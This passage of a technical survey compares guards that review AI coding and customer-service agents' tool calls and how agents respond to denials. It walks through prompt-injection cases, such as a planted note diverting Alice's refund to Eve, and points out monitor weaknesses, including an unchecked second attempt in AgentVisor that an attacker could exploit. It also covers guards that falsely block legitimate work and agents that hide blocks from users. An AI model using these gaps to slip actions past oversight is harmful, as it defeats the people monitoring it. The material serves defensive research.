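| 10,000 real tool calls | Safe calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage only reviews calls that the first has flagged, so it can remove blocks but not add them. It removes most false blocks and some correct ones. The 17% figure is about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

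In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push. This is a problem because the system relies on consent to decide which blocks to lift. Anthropic tried to fix it by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

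Even a low false-block rate matters in a long session. If each safe call has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block. If a block ended the session, more than half of these sessions would fail because of a false block. Anthropic says that when a denial lets the agent continue, a false block requires only a single retry, and the agent usually finds an alternative.

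That is probably right for most coding tasks, where there are several ways to do the same thing. But the agent's first choice was fine, and the alternative may be slower or leave part of the job undone. If the agent doesn't mention the block, the user may never learn why the result is worse. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the agent finds an alternative or how good the alternatives are.

These rates are for the March version, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Anthropic later extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

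The main evidence in the announcement is a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen fifty or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, but the decline over a session is consistent with people ceasing to read the prompts.

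Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After changes to the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This test and the tester study measure whether the classifier blocks the right calls, not how the agent responds to a denial.

### Warnings attached to tool results

Auto mode also checks tool results. A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans file contents, web pages and command output for text that seems intended to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning, before Claude reads the result, to treat the content as suspect and go by what the user asked for.

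The tool has already run by the time the warning appears, and Claude still receives the content. This is reasonable for a web page that has both useful documentation and a planted instruction, or for a harmless article about prompt injection. Because the agent still has the content, a false alarm does little harm, but the warning works only if the model heeds it.

The two checks complement each other. Suppose someone has planted an instruction in Ana's README to delete the shared cache. The probe may flag the README when the agent reads it. If the probe misses the instruction, or the agent follows it despite the warning, the agent still has to propose a deletion, and the classifier then compares that call with Ana's request without having read the README. Anthropic argues that an attack is much less likely to get past both. The March post gives no separate error rate for the probe, so it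 is hard to tell how much the warnings contribute.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs doesn't settle this. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to improve.

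Claude Code treats the work of subagents similarly. Before a subagent starts, the classifier checks the task the main agent has given it and can block the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did, because something it read may have misled it. If the classifier finds a problem in this review, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report to the main agent, with a security warning at the top. Discarding the report wouldn't undo anything the subagent had done, and the main agent may need it to find out what happened. If the classifier is unavailable for this review, the report includes a note to verify the work before acting on it.

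### Cursor Auto-review

Cursor released Auto-review on May 29, 2026. It covers shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside tools through MCP. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, and that other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits. The rest go to a classifier. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside, and the classifier reviews that request.

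Cursor's classifier can open files and search the project before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the example of `python script.py`, which may be safe or dangerous depending on what the file contains. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, can judge a script that Claude wrote during the session but may have little information about one that already existed. The disadvantage of Cursor's design is that an attacker who can edit a project file may be able to write text in it aimed directly at the classifier.

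When Cursor's Auto-review classifier blocks a call, it returns an explanation to the agent. The agent can narrow the action, use another tool or leave out the risky step. If the agent decides that the action makes sense despite the explanation, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt, so a person can correct a false block after a single refusal. But this depends on how well the agent judges when to ask. If it gives up too easily, the user won't learn of the false block, and if it is overconfident, the user will again get the frequent prompts that Auto-review was meant to reduce.

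Users can also give the classifier instructions in plain English, such as to require approval for every AWS command. Cursor treats these as guidance that makes a block more or less likely. Its launch note, *Auto-review Run Mode*, warns that the classifier can wrongly allow or wrongly block actions and is "not a security boundary".

The classifier's answers can also vary from one run to the next. During testing, Gomes and McPeak looked for cases in which it allowed the same call six times and blocked it four times. Such splits usually meant that the policy was too vague, so they tightened it to make the answers more consistent. A denial in such a case is misleading to the agent, because an identical retry could succeed.

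Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of Auto-review chats have at least one interruption. They add that some enterprise customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. In *Running auto mode in production*, published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts from one team at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a denial. These percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of actions and others are shares of chats or sessions.

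| Source | Share | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.4% | False blocks, among safe tool calls in a test |
| Vorwerck | About 10% | Sessions of one team with at least one denial |
| Gomes and McPeak | About 4% | Blocks, among actions the classifier reviewed |
| Gomes and McPeak | About 7% | Auto-review chats with at least one interruption |
| Gomes and McPeak | Roughly 40% | Blocks, among actions at some enterprise customers earlier |

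A chat can contain many actions, and a blocked action doesn't always interrupt the user, so the change from 40% to 7% doesn't establish a nearly sixfold improvement. If the classifier blocked 4% of reviewed actions, a chat with 25 of them would average one block, but the user would see no prompt if the agent found another way each time. Gomes and McPeak also don't say which controls produced the 40%, or how many actions those customers' chats contained.

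Both companies are reporting on their own products, and Anthropic commissioned the outside tests it cites. Gomes and McPeak say that in most blocked cases the agent can use the feedback to continue in a safer, narrower way. They don't say how they judged what was safer, or how often the agent then completed the user's task correctly.

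## LeanGuard: naming the broken rule compared with a bare refusal

Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of denial message using LeanGuard, their guard for customer-service agents. They kept the policy fixed and gave blocked agents either a bare denial or one that also named the broken rule and hinted at how to fix the call. The figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor don't compare denial wordings.

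### When LeanGuard admits a call

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A permit authorizes a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition such as the customer's confirmation, and a forbid rules an action out. Before each call, the guard collects the context c, which consists of the proposed call, relevant facts from the company's database and the history of the session. It then applies this formula:

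```text
D(c) = allow  ⇔  ⋁ p(c)  ∧  ⋀ r(c)  ∧  ⋀ ¬f(c)  ∧  ErrorFree(c)
```

Here p, r and f range over the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. The guard allows the call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and the evaluation produced no error. The guard denies by default any call that no permit covers, and a broad permit doesn't override an unmet requirement.

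The last condition deals with missing data. If a forbid rule blocks refunds on flagged accounts and the database doesn't return the flag, LeanGuard treats the missing flag as an error and blocks the call. A carelessly written program might treat the missing flag as "not flagged" and let the refund through.

Rules can also refer to earlier events. The retail policy, for example, requires the agent to read an order's status before changing the order. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision matches a separate logical definition of the policy for every possible history. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the company's written rules into Lean. A language model drafted that translation, and people corrected it by hand. A denial therefore names the Lean rule that the action broke, but that rule may misstate the company's written one.

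The customer-service policies contain no forbids, because every prohibition is written as a requirement. The airline's limits on cancellation have the same form as the rule that the customer must confirm a change. "Requirement not met" therefore doesn't tell the agent whether the denial is correctable or final. The agent has to work that out from the rule's name, the evidence or the hint.

### From the denial to a corrected call

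In Sankar and colleagues' retail example, a customer wants to exchange an item and there is a price difference to pay. An attacker has planted a note in a tool's output claiming that the customer has already approved the exchange. The agent follows the note and proposes an exchange that charges the difference to the attacker's gift card.

LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the customer's account. The note can't satisfy either requirement, since the guard checks them against the database and its own record of events, never against text in tool outputs.

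With feedback, the agent receives the identifiers of the failed rules, including `retail.confirmation`, the evidence, and the hint "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The agent asks, and the customer confirms on a separate screen the agent doesn't control. The agent then resends the exchange, and LeanGuard admits it.

Even if the customer had confirmed the original call, LeanGuard would have blocked it, because the formula needs every requirement to hold and the gift card would still fail. If the hint mentioned only the confirmation, the agent would have to find the gift card problem in the list of failed rules. A confirmation also covers only the exact call the customer saw, and only once. If the customer approved a charge to one card and the agent then sent a call with another, LeanGuard would block that call too.

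LeanGuard records the exchange as under way before it runs the tool. If the tool times out, the agent can't repeat the exchange while nobody knows whether the first attempt worked.

### Three arms on the same tasks

The tasks came from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, uses the company's tools and has to follow a written policy. In retail, for instance, the agent must list the details of any database change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A program scores each episode by checking the final state of the databases and, in some tasks, what the agent told the customer.

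Sankar and colleagues used 278 of these tasks (114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom). Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted every task once in each of three arms, giving 1,390 episodes per arm. One arm had no guard. In the other two, LeanGuard enforced the same policy but returned a bare denial in one arm and an explained denial in the other.

The explained denial combined the rule, the evidence and the hint, so the experiment can't show which of them made a difference. For example, an agent may have followed the hint "ask the customer to confirm" and ignored the name of the rule.

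All five models belong to one family and are much smaller than the models behind most commercial coding agents. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, also played the customer. Barres and colleagues found that their own simulated customers made mistakes in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones, and about a quarter of those mistakes made the task impossible. They used a different model for the customer, so the rates in this experiment may differ. But if a simulated customer wrongly refuses to confirm, a correctable denial becomes a failure, however good the message is.

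### Fewer repeated calls, more recoveries

In the table, the figure before each arrow is for bare denials and the figure after it is for explained denials. Attempts per action is the number of blocked calls divided by the number of distinct denied actions.

| Model | Blocked calls | Distinct denied actions | Attempts per action | Recovered actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 426 → 383 | 307 → 276 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 5 → 5 |
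| Qwen3.5-2B | 271 → 144 | 141 → 104 | 1.92 → 1.38 | 8 → 13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91 → 62 | 56 → 42 | 1.63 → 1.48 | 9 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88 → 57 | 57 → 46 | 1.54 → 1.24 | 9 → 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 107 → 73 | 59 → 58 | 1.81 → 1.26 | 3 → 10 |
| All | 983 → 719 | 620 → 526 | 1.59 → 1.37 | 34 → 48 |

Agents recovered 9.1% of denied actions when the denial named the broken rule, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. If naming the rule had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty (p = 0.02).

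Blocked calls fell by 264. At the old rate of 1.59 attempts per action, 526 denied actions would have produced about 834 blocked calls, so about 149 of the drop came from fewer distinct denied actions and about 115 from fewer repeats. An agent that has learned a rule may avoid breaking it with its next call, which would reduce the number of denied actions, but chance differences between the runs could also reduce it.

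Sankar and colleagues also tracked the agent's next attempt at the same action after each denial. Agents repeated the identical call and were denied again after 30% of bare denials and 22% of explained ones. They met the missing requirement and got the same call allowed after 4% of bare denials and 7% of explained ones.

The smallest model made as many attempts per action with the explanation as without it, and recovered five actions in each arm. It may be too weak to use the explanation. The 2-billion-parameter model, by contrast, accounts for nearly half of the total fall in blocked calls.

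Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) provide some evidence from stronger models. In *PolicyGuard*, they ran the same benchmark's airline tasks with GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On tasks that required changing a booking, a guard with fixed error texts lengthened the conversation by 3.9 to 5.8 turns, depending on the model. Their own guard, in which a reviewing model names the missing step, added 1.7 to 3.8 turns. They attribute the difference to blind retries after the fixed texts. However, the fixed-text guard also blocked 71% to 79% of proposed changes, while theirs blocked 37% to 58%, so some of the extra turns may come from extra blocks. LeanGuard's two guarded arms avoid this problem because they share one policy.

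### Task success

| Tasks solved (%) | No guard | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Airline | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Telecom | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| All | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

With bare denials, the guard lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). With explained denials, the drop was 1.8 points, which is not significant (p = 0.21). The difference between the two kinds of denial is not significant either (p = 0.13), so the results are consistent with explanations recovering about half of the loss or having no effect on task success.

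Agents solved about 28 more tasks out of 1,390 with explained denials than with bare ones, and recoveries can't account for most of that gain. Agents solved 25 episodes that contained a recovered action in the bare arm and 35 in the explained arm, so the other 18 or so extra tasks came from episodes without a recovery. About 11 of the 28 came from the smallest model, whose retries and recoveries did not improve. Agents may have avoided some denials altogether, but chance probably explains part of the gain.

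Nearly all of the drop in task success caused by the guard was in retail, where the explanation hardly helped. A repeat with the 4-billion-parameter model, on 40 retail tasks with four runs each, had a similar result: success fell from 86.9% without a guard to 75.0% with explained denials. One possible cause is a rule that lets an agent modify each order only once. This rule, one of two that are stricter than the written policy, blocked 158 calls. Once an agent has modified an order, no hint would help it meet the requirement. Sankar and colleagues don't say how much of the retail loss this rule caused.

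### The largest model's lower score

Qwen3.8-27B recovered ten actions with explained denials and three with bare ones, but it solved fewer tasks with explanations (71.2%) than without them (75.9%). The difference in tasks solved is not significant (p = 0.16), but it would be a concern if explanations made the most capable model solve fewer tasks.

Sankar and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that they did. They ran every episode from the beginning with random sampling, so what the agent and the customer said could differ between runs from the first turn onward. The two guarded arms differ only in what the agent reads after a denial, so the wording can't have affected an agent that never received one.

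The agent solved 73 tasks in one arm but not the other, 43 in the bare arm and 30 in the explained arm. In 35 of those 43, the agent never received a denial in the explained arm, so the explanation can't have caused the failure. In 51 of the 73, it received no denial in either arm. Of the 22 tasks with a denial in at least one arm, the agent solved 13 only in the bare arm and nine only in the explained arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

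The same argument also casts doubt on the other four models' gains. If the largest model can lose 13 tasks by chance, the 2-billion-parameter model can also gain many of its 16 by chance. Sankar and colleagues publish this breakdown only for the model whose score fell. A cleaner experiment would be to save the conversation at the first denial and continue two copies of it with different messages, so that everything before the denial is identical.

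### Violations that the guard let through

An explanation could also help an agent get a forbidden action past the guard. Such actions wouldn't appear as violations in LeanGuard's log, because the guard approved every call that ran. Sankar and colleagues therefore used a language model to look for executed calls that broke the company's written policy, which is broader than the Lean version.

The judge flagged 9.7% of episodes without a guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with explained denials. The difference between the two kinds of denial isn't significant (p = 0.30). With roughly 1,350 episodes in each arm, a simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.9 to +2.8 percentage points, so explaining denials could still modestly increase the share of flagged episodes.

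The judge is also imprecise. It was Qwen3.8-27B again, so it graded its own episodes as well, and it didn't see all of the guard's evidence. For instance, it flagged 18 roaming activations that LeanGuard had allowed because the phone line was abroad.

Some of its objections were sound. The experiment had no real confirmation screen, so another model call decided whether the customer had agreed to the exact action. That model sometimes made mistakes, such as dropping a spending limit the customer had set. These errors are a particular concern for explained denials, because the hint is often to obtain this same record of the customer's agreement. Still, disputes over whether the customer had consented to an action that needs confirmation made up about 39% of the flagged calls in both arms.

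### Why most denied actions never run

The recovery rate of 9.1% partly reflects the mix of denials. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy denials from both guarded arms by what would have fixed them.

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| One of its own tools, in place of a tool it may not use | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
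| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy does not allow the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, about a fifth of all denials, no retry would have been right. Most of the 534 wrong-tool denials come from telecom agents that tried to operate the customer's own phone. In Barres and colleagues' telecom tasks, only the customer can switch off airplane mode or reinsert the SIM card, so the agent has to ask them to do it. An agent that responds to the denial by asking the customer and gets the phone working has acted correctly, but the denial doesn't count as recovered because the blocked call never runs. The 344 cases and the wrong-tool denials together make up more than half of all denials.

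The low recovery rate still partly reflects failures by the agents. In both arms, agents solved about three quarters of the episodes in which they recovered an action, but only about 35% of those with a denial and no recovery. Part of that gap must reflect easier tasks and more capable models, since both make recovery and success more likely. A better measure of recovery would count only the denials that the agent could lift.

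An explanation also can't help if nobody can meet the condition. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in sessions where the agent had no permission to write data and no way to get that permission. The success rate of indirect prompt injection fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. All denials in the guarded sessions included explanations, so this test doesn't show what the wording contributed under attack. Ma and colleagues address that question using three forms of feedback.

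### Letting Lean search for the correction

Even after an explained denial, the agent has to construct the corrected call itself. Sankar and colleagues also tried what they call proof-guided repair, in which Lean searches for a similar call that the policy allows. If x stands for the original values in the call and C for a list of possible edits, the search looks for new values x′ that satisfy this condition:

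```text
∃ x′ ∈ C :  EditOK(x, x′)  ∧  D(c(x′)) = allow
```

`EditOK` defines which edits preserve what the user wanted, and c(x′) is the old context with the new values in the call. Suppose an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The search can change the 70 to 40 if the task permits a smaller amount. It uses no language model. It tries up to 32 edits in order of preference and returns the first for which it can prove that the policy allows the call.

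Sankar and colleagues ran the search on the 252 denials that different values could fix. It found a proved repair for 88 of them, or 35%, in a median of 2 milliseconds per denial. Of those repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, not that the customer wants it. One of Barres and colleagues' simulated customers wants to cancel an order, but only if the refund goes on a gift card. Changing where the refund goes would satisfy the policy but go against the customer's wishes. `EditOK` is supposed to exclude such edits, but it can do so only if someone has recorded what the customer will accept. Where the policy requires confirmation, the customer also has to approve the new values.

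The search ran on saved episodes, so no agent saw a repair, and the effect of repairs on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same repair unaided, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with seven of the other 66. That suggests the repairs were sensible, although an agent able to find one was also more likely to finish the task. A live version would resemble runok's `fix_suggestion`, except that the guard would compute the suggestion for the blocked call and check it against every rule before the agent read it.

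## MetaPermit and AgentVisor: structured feedback to an agent that may have been hijacked

In Sankar and colleagues' comparison of explained and bare denials, the agents broke rules by mistake, not because of an attack. After a prompt injection, the model that receives the denial message has already followed the attacker's text once and still has that text in its context. The message should bring the agent back to the user's task, but it must also do no harm if the agent keeps following the attacker. The guards MetaPermit and AgentVisor both return structured feedback in this situation, but they treat the agent's second attempt very differently.

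### Alice's refund

Ma and colleagues use a payment example to explain MetaPermit. Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. An attacker, Eve, has planted a note in Alice's transaction history, in which she poses as Alice and asks for $1,500 to be sent to Eve. The agent reads the history, follows the note, and proposes a `send_money` call with Eve's account as the recipient.

Banning `send_money` would stop both the theft and the refund. MetaPermit blocks only this call, because its recipient doesn't match Alice's request, and tells the agent why. The agent then proposes the transfer with Bob's account, and MetaPermit allows it. Ending the run at the first denial would also have protected Alice's money, but Bob would not have received his refund.

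### Five attributes and an ordered list of rules

For each proposed call, a language model reads the user's original request, the tool's description, the call's arguments and the results of earlier tool calls. It then picks a value for each of five attributes, but doesn't decide whether the call may run.

| Attribute | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` | Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | true, false |
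| `intent_clarity` | How clear is the user's goal? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| `intent_risk` | Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | Does the tool serve the user's goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| `intent_input_alignment` | Does the user's request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

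The transfer to Eve gets the values true, clear, high, direct and misaligned. The transfer to Bob differs only in the last value. If Alice didn't type Bob's account number, his number and Eve's may both come from the same transaction history. The model is instructed to classify a value found only in tool results as misaligned unless the user's request requires it, and the refund requires Bob's number but not Eve's.

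An ordinary program then goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

| Rule | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user didn't ask for an action | Deny |
| 2 | The goal is incomprehensible | Deny |
| 3 | The tool is misaligned | Deny |
| 4 | The arguments are misaligned | Deny |
| 5 | The goal is ambiguous and the risk is high | Deny |
| 6 | The tool is only supporting and the risk is high | Deny |
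| 7 | The risk is low | Allow |
| 8 | The goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite | Allow |
| 9 | Anything else | Deny |

Each rule has its own feedback. When Rule 4 blocks the transfer to Eve, the agent gets a message saying that the input doesn't align with the user's request, and an instruction to continue only with calls that the original goal needs. Where possible, the message also includes the unsupported value, which here is Eve's account. The feedback for Rules 2 and 5 is an instruction to ask the user for clarification.

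Because the first matching rule supplies the message, an agent that chose both the wrong tool and the wrong recipient learns only about the tool. The order also produces a misleading message when the guard can't parse its model's answer. The guard then fills in the most suspicious values, including an incomprehensible goal, so Rule 2 matches and the agent receives an instruction to clarify a request that may have been clear.

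### Why the feedback can't lift the block

The rule that decides whether to allow a call also produces the feedback, so the feedback can't change the verdict, and the guard checks any new call against the same rules. Like Claude Code's classifier, the guard's model doesn't receive the agent's own messages, so a hijacked agent can't sway it by replying that Alice approved the payment to Eve.

The same restriction is a problem for denials that ask for clarification. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the guard's model received the original request and the tool results, but no later messages from the user. If Alice clarified what she meant, her answer could affect the verdict only if the harness added it to the request.

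The rules are deterministic, but the model can assign different attribute values to the same request. Ma and colleagues ran 50 authorization queries 20 times each with identical inputs, and only 42% of the queries got the same verdict every time. On average, 90% of a query's runs produced its most common verdict. Retrying an unchanged request can therefore sometimes succeed, as with Cursor's classifier.

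A separate test suggests that this instability rarely lets a malicious call through. Ma and colleagues gave the guard 95 malicious calls together with an injection that disclosed the attributes and the conditions for approval. MetaPermit blocked all 95, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The injection lowered the assessed risk in 17% of cases. It also changed a few values of `intent_is_action` and `intent_clarity`, which are supposed to depend only on the user's request. The same model fills in all five attributes after reading the tool results, so planted text can influence them.

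### Structured feedback, a bare refusal and silence

To test whether the feedback helps, Ma and colleagues reran 70 attack cases with three different responses to a denial. The cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with instructions planted in the data, and from AgentDyn, an extension with longer, more open-ended tasks. From each combination of seven task suites and five attack templates, they chose two cases that triggered denials. Both the agent and the guard used MiniMax-M2.7.

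| Response to a denial | Task success | Attack success | Recovery | Repeated denials | Later tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured feedback | 60.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 4.94 |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 0% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 4.33 |
| Silence | 50.0% | 2.9% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 5.26 |

Among cases with a denial, recovery is the share in which the agent still completed the user's task, and repeated denials are the share with at least two blocked calls. The last column counts tool calls after the first denial.

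Agents recovered most often after structured feedback. They recovered less often after a bare refusal or silence, at about the same rate for both. They made the fewest later calls after a bare refusal, which would be consistent with giving up sooner. Even with structured feedback, more than half of the agents were blocked a second time.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Agents completed 42 tasks with structured feedback and 37 with the bare refusal. Even if the 42 included all of the 37, a paired test would give p = 0.06. The recovery rates are based on even fewer cases, because some reruns had no denial. The percentages imply 40 cases with a denial in the bare-refusal arm and 43 in the silent arm. In the bare-refusal arm, 24 of the 37 successes came from runs in which the guard blocked nothing, so the message can't have affected them.

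The 2.9% attack success rate after silence comes from two cases, which may be false positives. In the main experiment, the benchmark's checker counted six MetaPermit runs as successful attacks only because the attacker's target appeared in the model's private reasoning, although the model was rejecting the instruction in all six.

Many of the denials were probably false blocks of calls that the user's task needed. Without any defense, MiniMax-M2.7 carried out only 2.85% of the attacks in the full benchmark. In 11 of the 35 combinations of suite and attack, which supplied 22 of the 70 cases, it never carried out the attack. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how agents recover from an overcautious guard than of how hijacked agents respond to feedback.

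False blocks are a particular problem on AgentDyn, where useful information often comes from text the user didn't write. MetaPermit lowered MiniMax-M2.7's task success from 55% to 30% on the GitHub tasks and from 31% to 17% on the shopping tasks. After a false block, advice to keep to the original goal doesn't help much, because the agent was already pursuing it.

Results from Qwen3-235B, which is much easier to hijack, are better evidence that an agent can return to the user's task. Under an attack that presents the planted text as an important message, the undefended model carried out 57% of the attacks on travel tasks and completed 32% of the users' tasks. With MetaPermit, no attack succeeded and the model completed 76% of the users' tasks. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment with a bare refusal, so the wording's contribution is unknown.

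### AgentVisor's exception record

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from operating systems. When a program attempts something forbidden, the system can report an exception for the program to handle instead of shutting the program down. AgentVisor does the same for an agent, with a second model, the visor, as the guard.

The visor makes three checks in order. The suitability check tests whether the tool suits the agent's role, the taint check tests whether the call serves the user's goal, and the integrity check tests whether the arguments match what the user specified or what earlier steps established. The visor receives the system instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier calls. Like Claude Code's classifier, it doesn't read raw tool results.

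If a check fails, the visor writes a record with five fields. For Alice's refund, it could look like this:

| Field | What it contains | Alice's refund |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The check that failed | Integrity |
| `violated_rule` | A short name for the broken rule | Recipient not supported by the user's request |
| `rationale` | Why the call conflicts with the instructions, the request or the history | Alice asked for a refund to Bob, but this transfer would pay Eve. |
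| `constraints` | What the next call must do or avoid | Pay no one except Bob. Do not send more than $1,500. |
| `allowed_objective` | The part of the user's goal that the agent may still pursue | Refund Bob's overpayment of $1,500. |

The constraint needs careful wording. "Do not pay Eve" would be true, but an agent still under Eve's influence could obey it and pay another account that she controls. "Pay no one except Bob" rules out that account too.

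The last field restates the user's request, while MetaPermit's feedback mentions the original goal but doesn't necessarily spell it out. By the time of the denial, Alice's request may be many tool results back, while Eve's note is recent. Restating the request puts the legitimate goal next to the refusal and gives the agent something to do besides arguing with the refusal or giving up. The visor should take the wording from the user's request, because a goal copied from a tool result could be the attacker's.

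More detail can also help the attacker. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that infers from "permission denied" that a protected file exists and then emails this fact to an outsider. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a name or account label that the denial text repeats. For the refund, the agent needs to know that it must pay Bob, but not which accounts the bank monitors for fraud.

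### What AgentVisor's results measure

Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor on 629 AgentDojo attack cases, with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the visor. Against the strongest of seven attacks, it lowered attack success from 45.1% to 0.7% and raised task success from 57.7% to 63.8%. Against the simplest, which just adds the attacker's task to the data, it lowered attack success from 2.8% without a defense to 1.7%, but task success fell from 76.2% to 65.2%.

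Without its correction step, AgentVisor could only block, and task success under indirect prompt injection fell from 66.7% to 13.3%. Under direct injection, in which the attack is part of the user's own message, the visor rejected the whole request and task success fell from 85.6% to zero.

However, this doesn't show that the five fields work better than a shorter message. The block-only version removed both the explanation and the second attempt, and no agent in the test received a bare refusal followed by a chance to try again. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, agents could continue in all three arms, and even those that received no message completed half of the tasks, so the second attempt probably accounts for most of AgentVisor's large gain. Both teams also tested guards they had built themselves.

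The idea of correcting the agent predates both guards. *The Task Shield* (2024) describes a design that prevents misaligned calls and gives the agent several rounds of feedback. Ying and colleagues found little benefit from extra rounds. Task success under indirect injection rose from 73.2% with one round to 74.5% with two and 74.9% with three, but three rounds took 1.9 times as long.

### Feedback while the planted text remains in context

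Ying and colleagues' formula for the second attempt suggests another reason it works. The agent writes its revised call from the system instructions, the user's request, the sanitized history and the exception record, but not the raw text that contained the injection. If the implementation follows the formula, the agent gets better instructions and also stops reading the injected ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

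Tests of other guards also suggest that removing the planted text matters. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) argue in *SPILLWAY* that a model that has read an injection keeps working for the attacker after a block. When their guard refuses a call, it prompts the agent to reissue the call with values from the user's request. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the guard stopped every attack on Slack tasks, but the agent completed only 18% of the tasks. Adding a filter that removed suspicious text before the agent read it raised task success to 29% on Slack tasks and from 24% to 34% on travel tasks.

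*AgentSentry* (2026) reports a larger difference for Qwen3-Max on 560 AgentDojo office tasks under attack. A version that only blocked the agent let no attacks through but completed 55% of the tasks, fewer than the undefended agent. When the agent could continue with a cleaned context, it completed another 207 tasks, again with no successful attack. As with AgentVisor, the block-only version also stopped the agent from continuing, so the cleaning may not explain the whole difference.

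Cleaning isn't always necessary. MetaPermit leaves the planted text in the conversation, and Qwen3-235B still completed most of the travel tasks. The larger model may be better at using the feedback, although the guards and tests also differ.

Cleaning the history can also remove information the agent needs. Bob's account number may appear only in the transaction history that contains Eve's note. If the sanitized history leaves out the number, the agent knows that it should pay Bob but not where to send the money. It has to read the transactions again, which puts the note back in its context.

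### Checking the revised call

MetaPermit checks a revised call like any other, so rule 4 should also block a second attempt that changes only the amount or uses another of Eve's accounts.

AgentVisor doesn't make this second check. According to Ying and colleagues, the agent revises its call once and the harness immediately executes the revised call. Their equations and step-by-step algorithm match this description. The visor examines the agent's later steps as usual.

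The constraints in the exception record are therefore only advice, even though the visor has just concluded that an attacker may be directing the agent. The agent's next call runs regardless of what it contains. An attacker who knew this could plant a note naming a second account to try after a refusal. The visor would block the first transfer, and the harness would then execute the second. Removing the planted text before the revision would make this less likely, but an instruction that survived in the history summary could still reach the agent.

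This weakness led to few successful attacks in Ying and colleagues' tests. Indirect injection attacks succeeded 1.73% of the time with one, two or three rounds of correction. If the extra rounds included new checks of the revised call, as their phrase "additional audit rounds" suggests, those checks didn't lower the success rate. But the attacks weren't designed to respond to a denial. Even the adaptive attack tried to get the visor to skip its check and didn't target the unchecked second attempt.

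Checking again adds a model call and gives the agent another chance to hit a false block. Ma and colleagues' agents often received more than one denial. Unlimited retries would also give a hijacked agent more chances to get a bad call approved. Ma and colleagues limited each task to 15 rounds of tool use, which caps the number of attempts but doesn't distinguish a confused agent from a persistent attacker.

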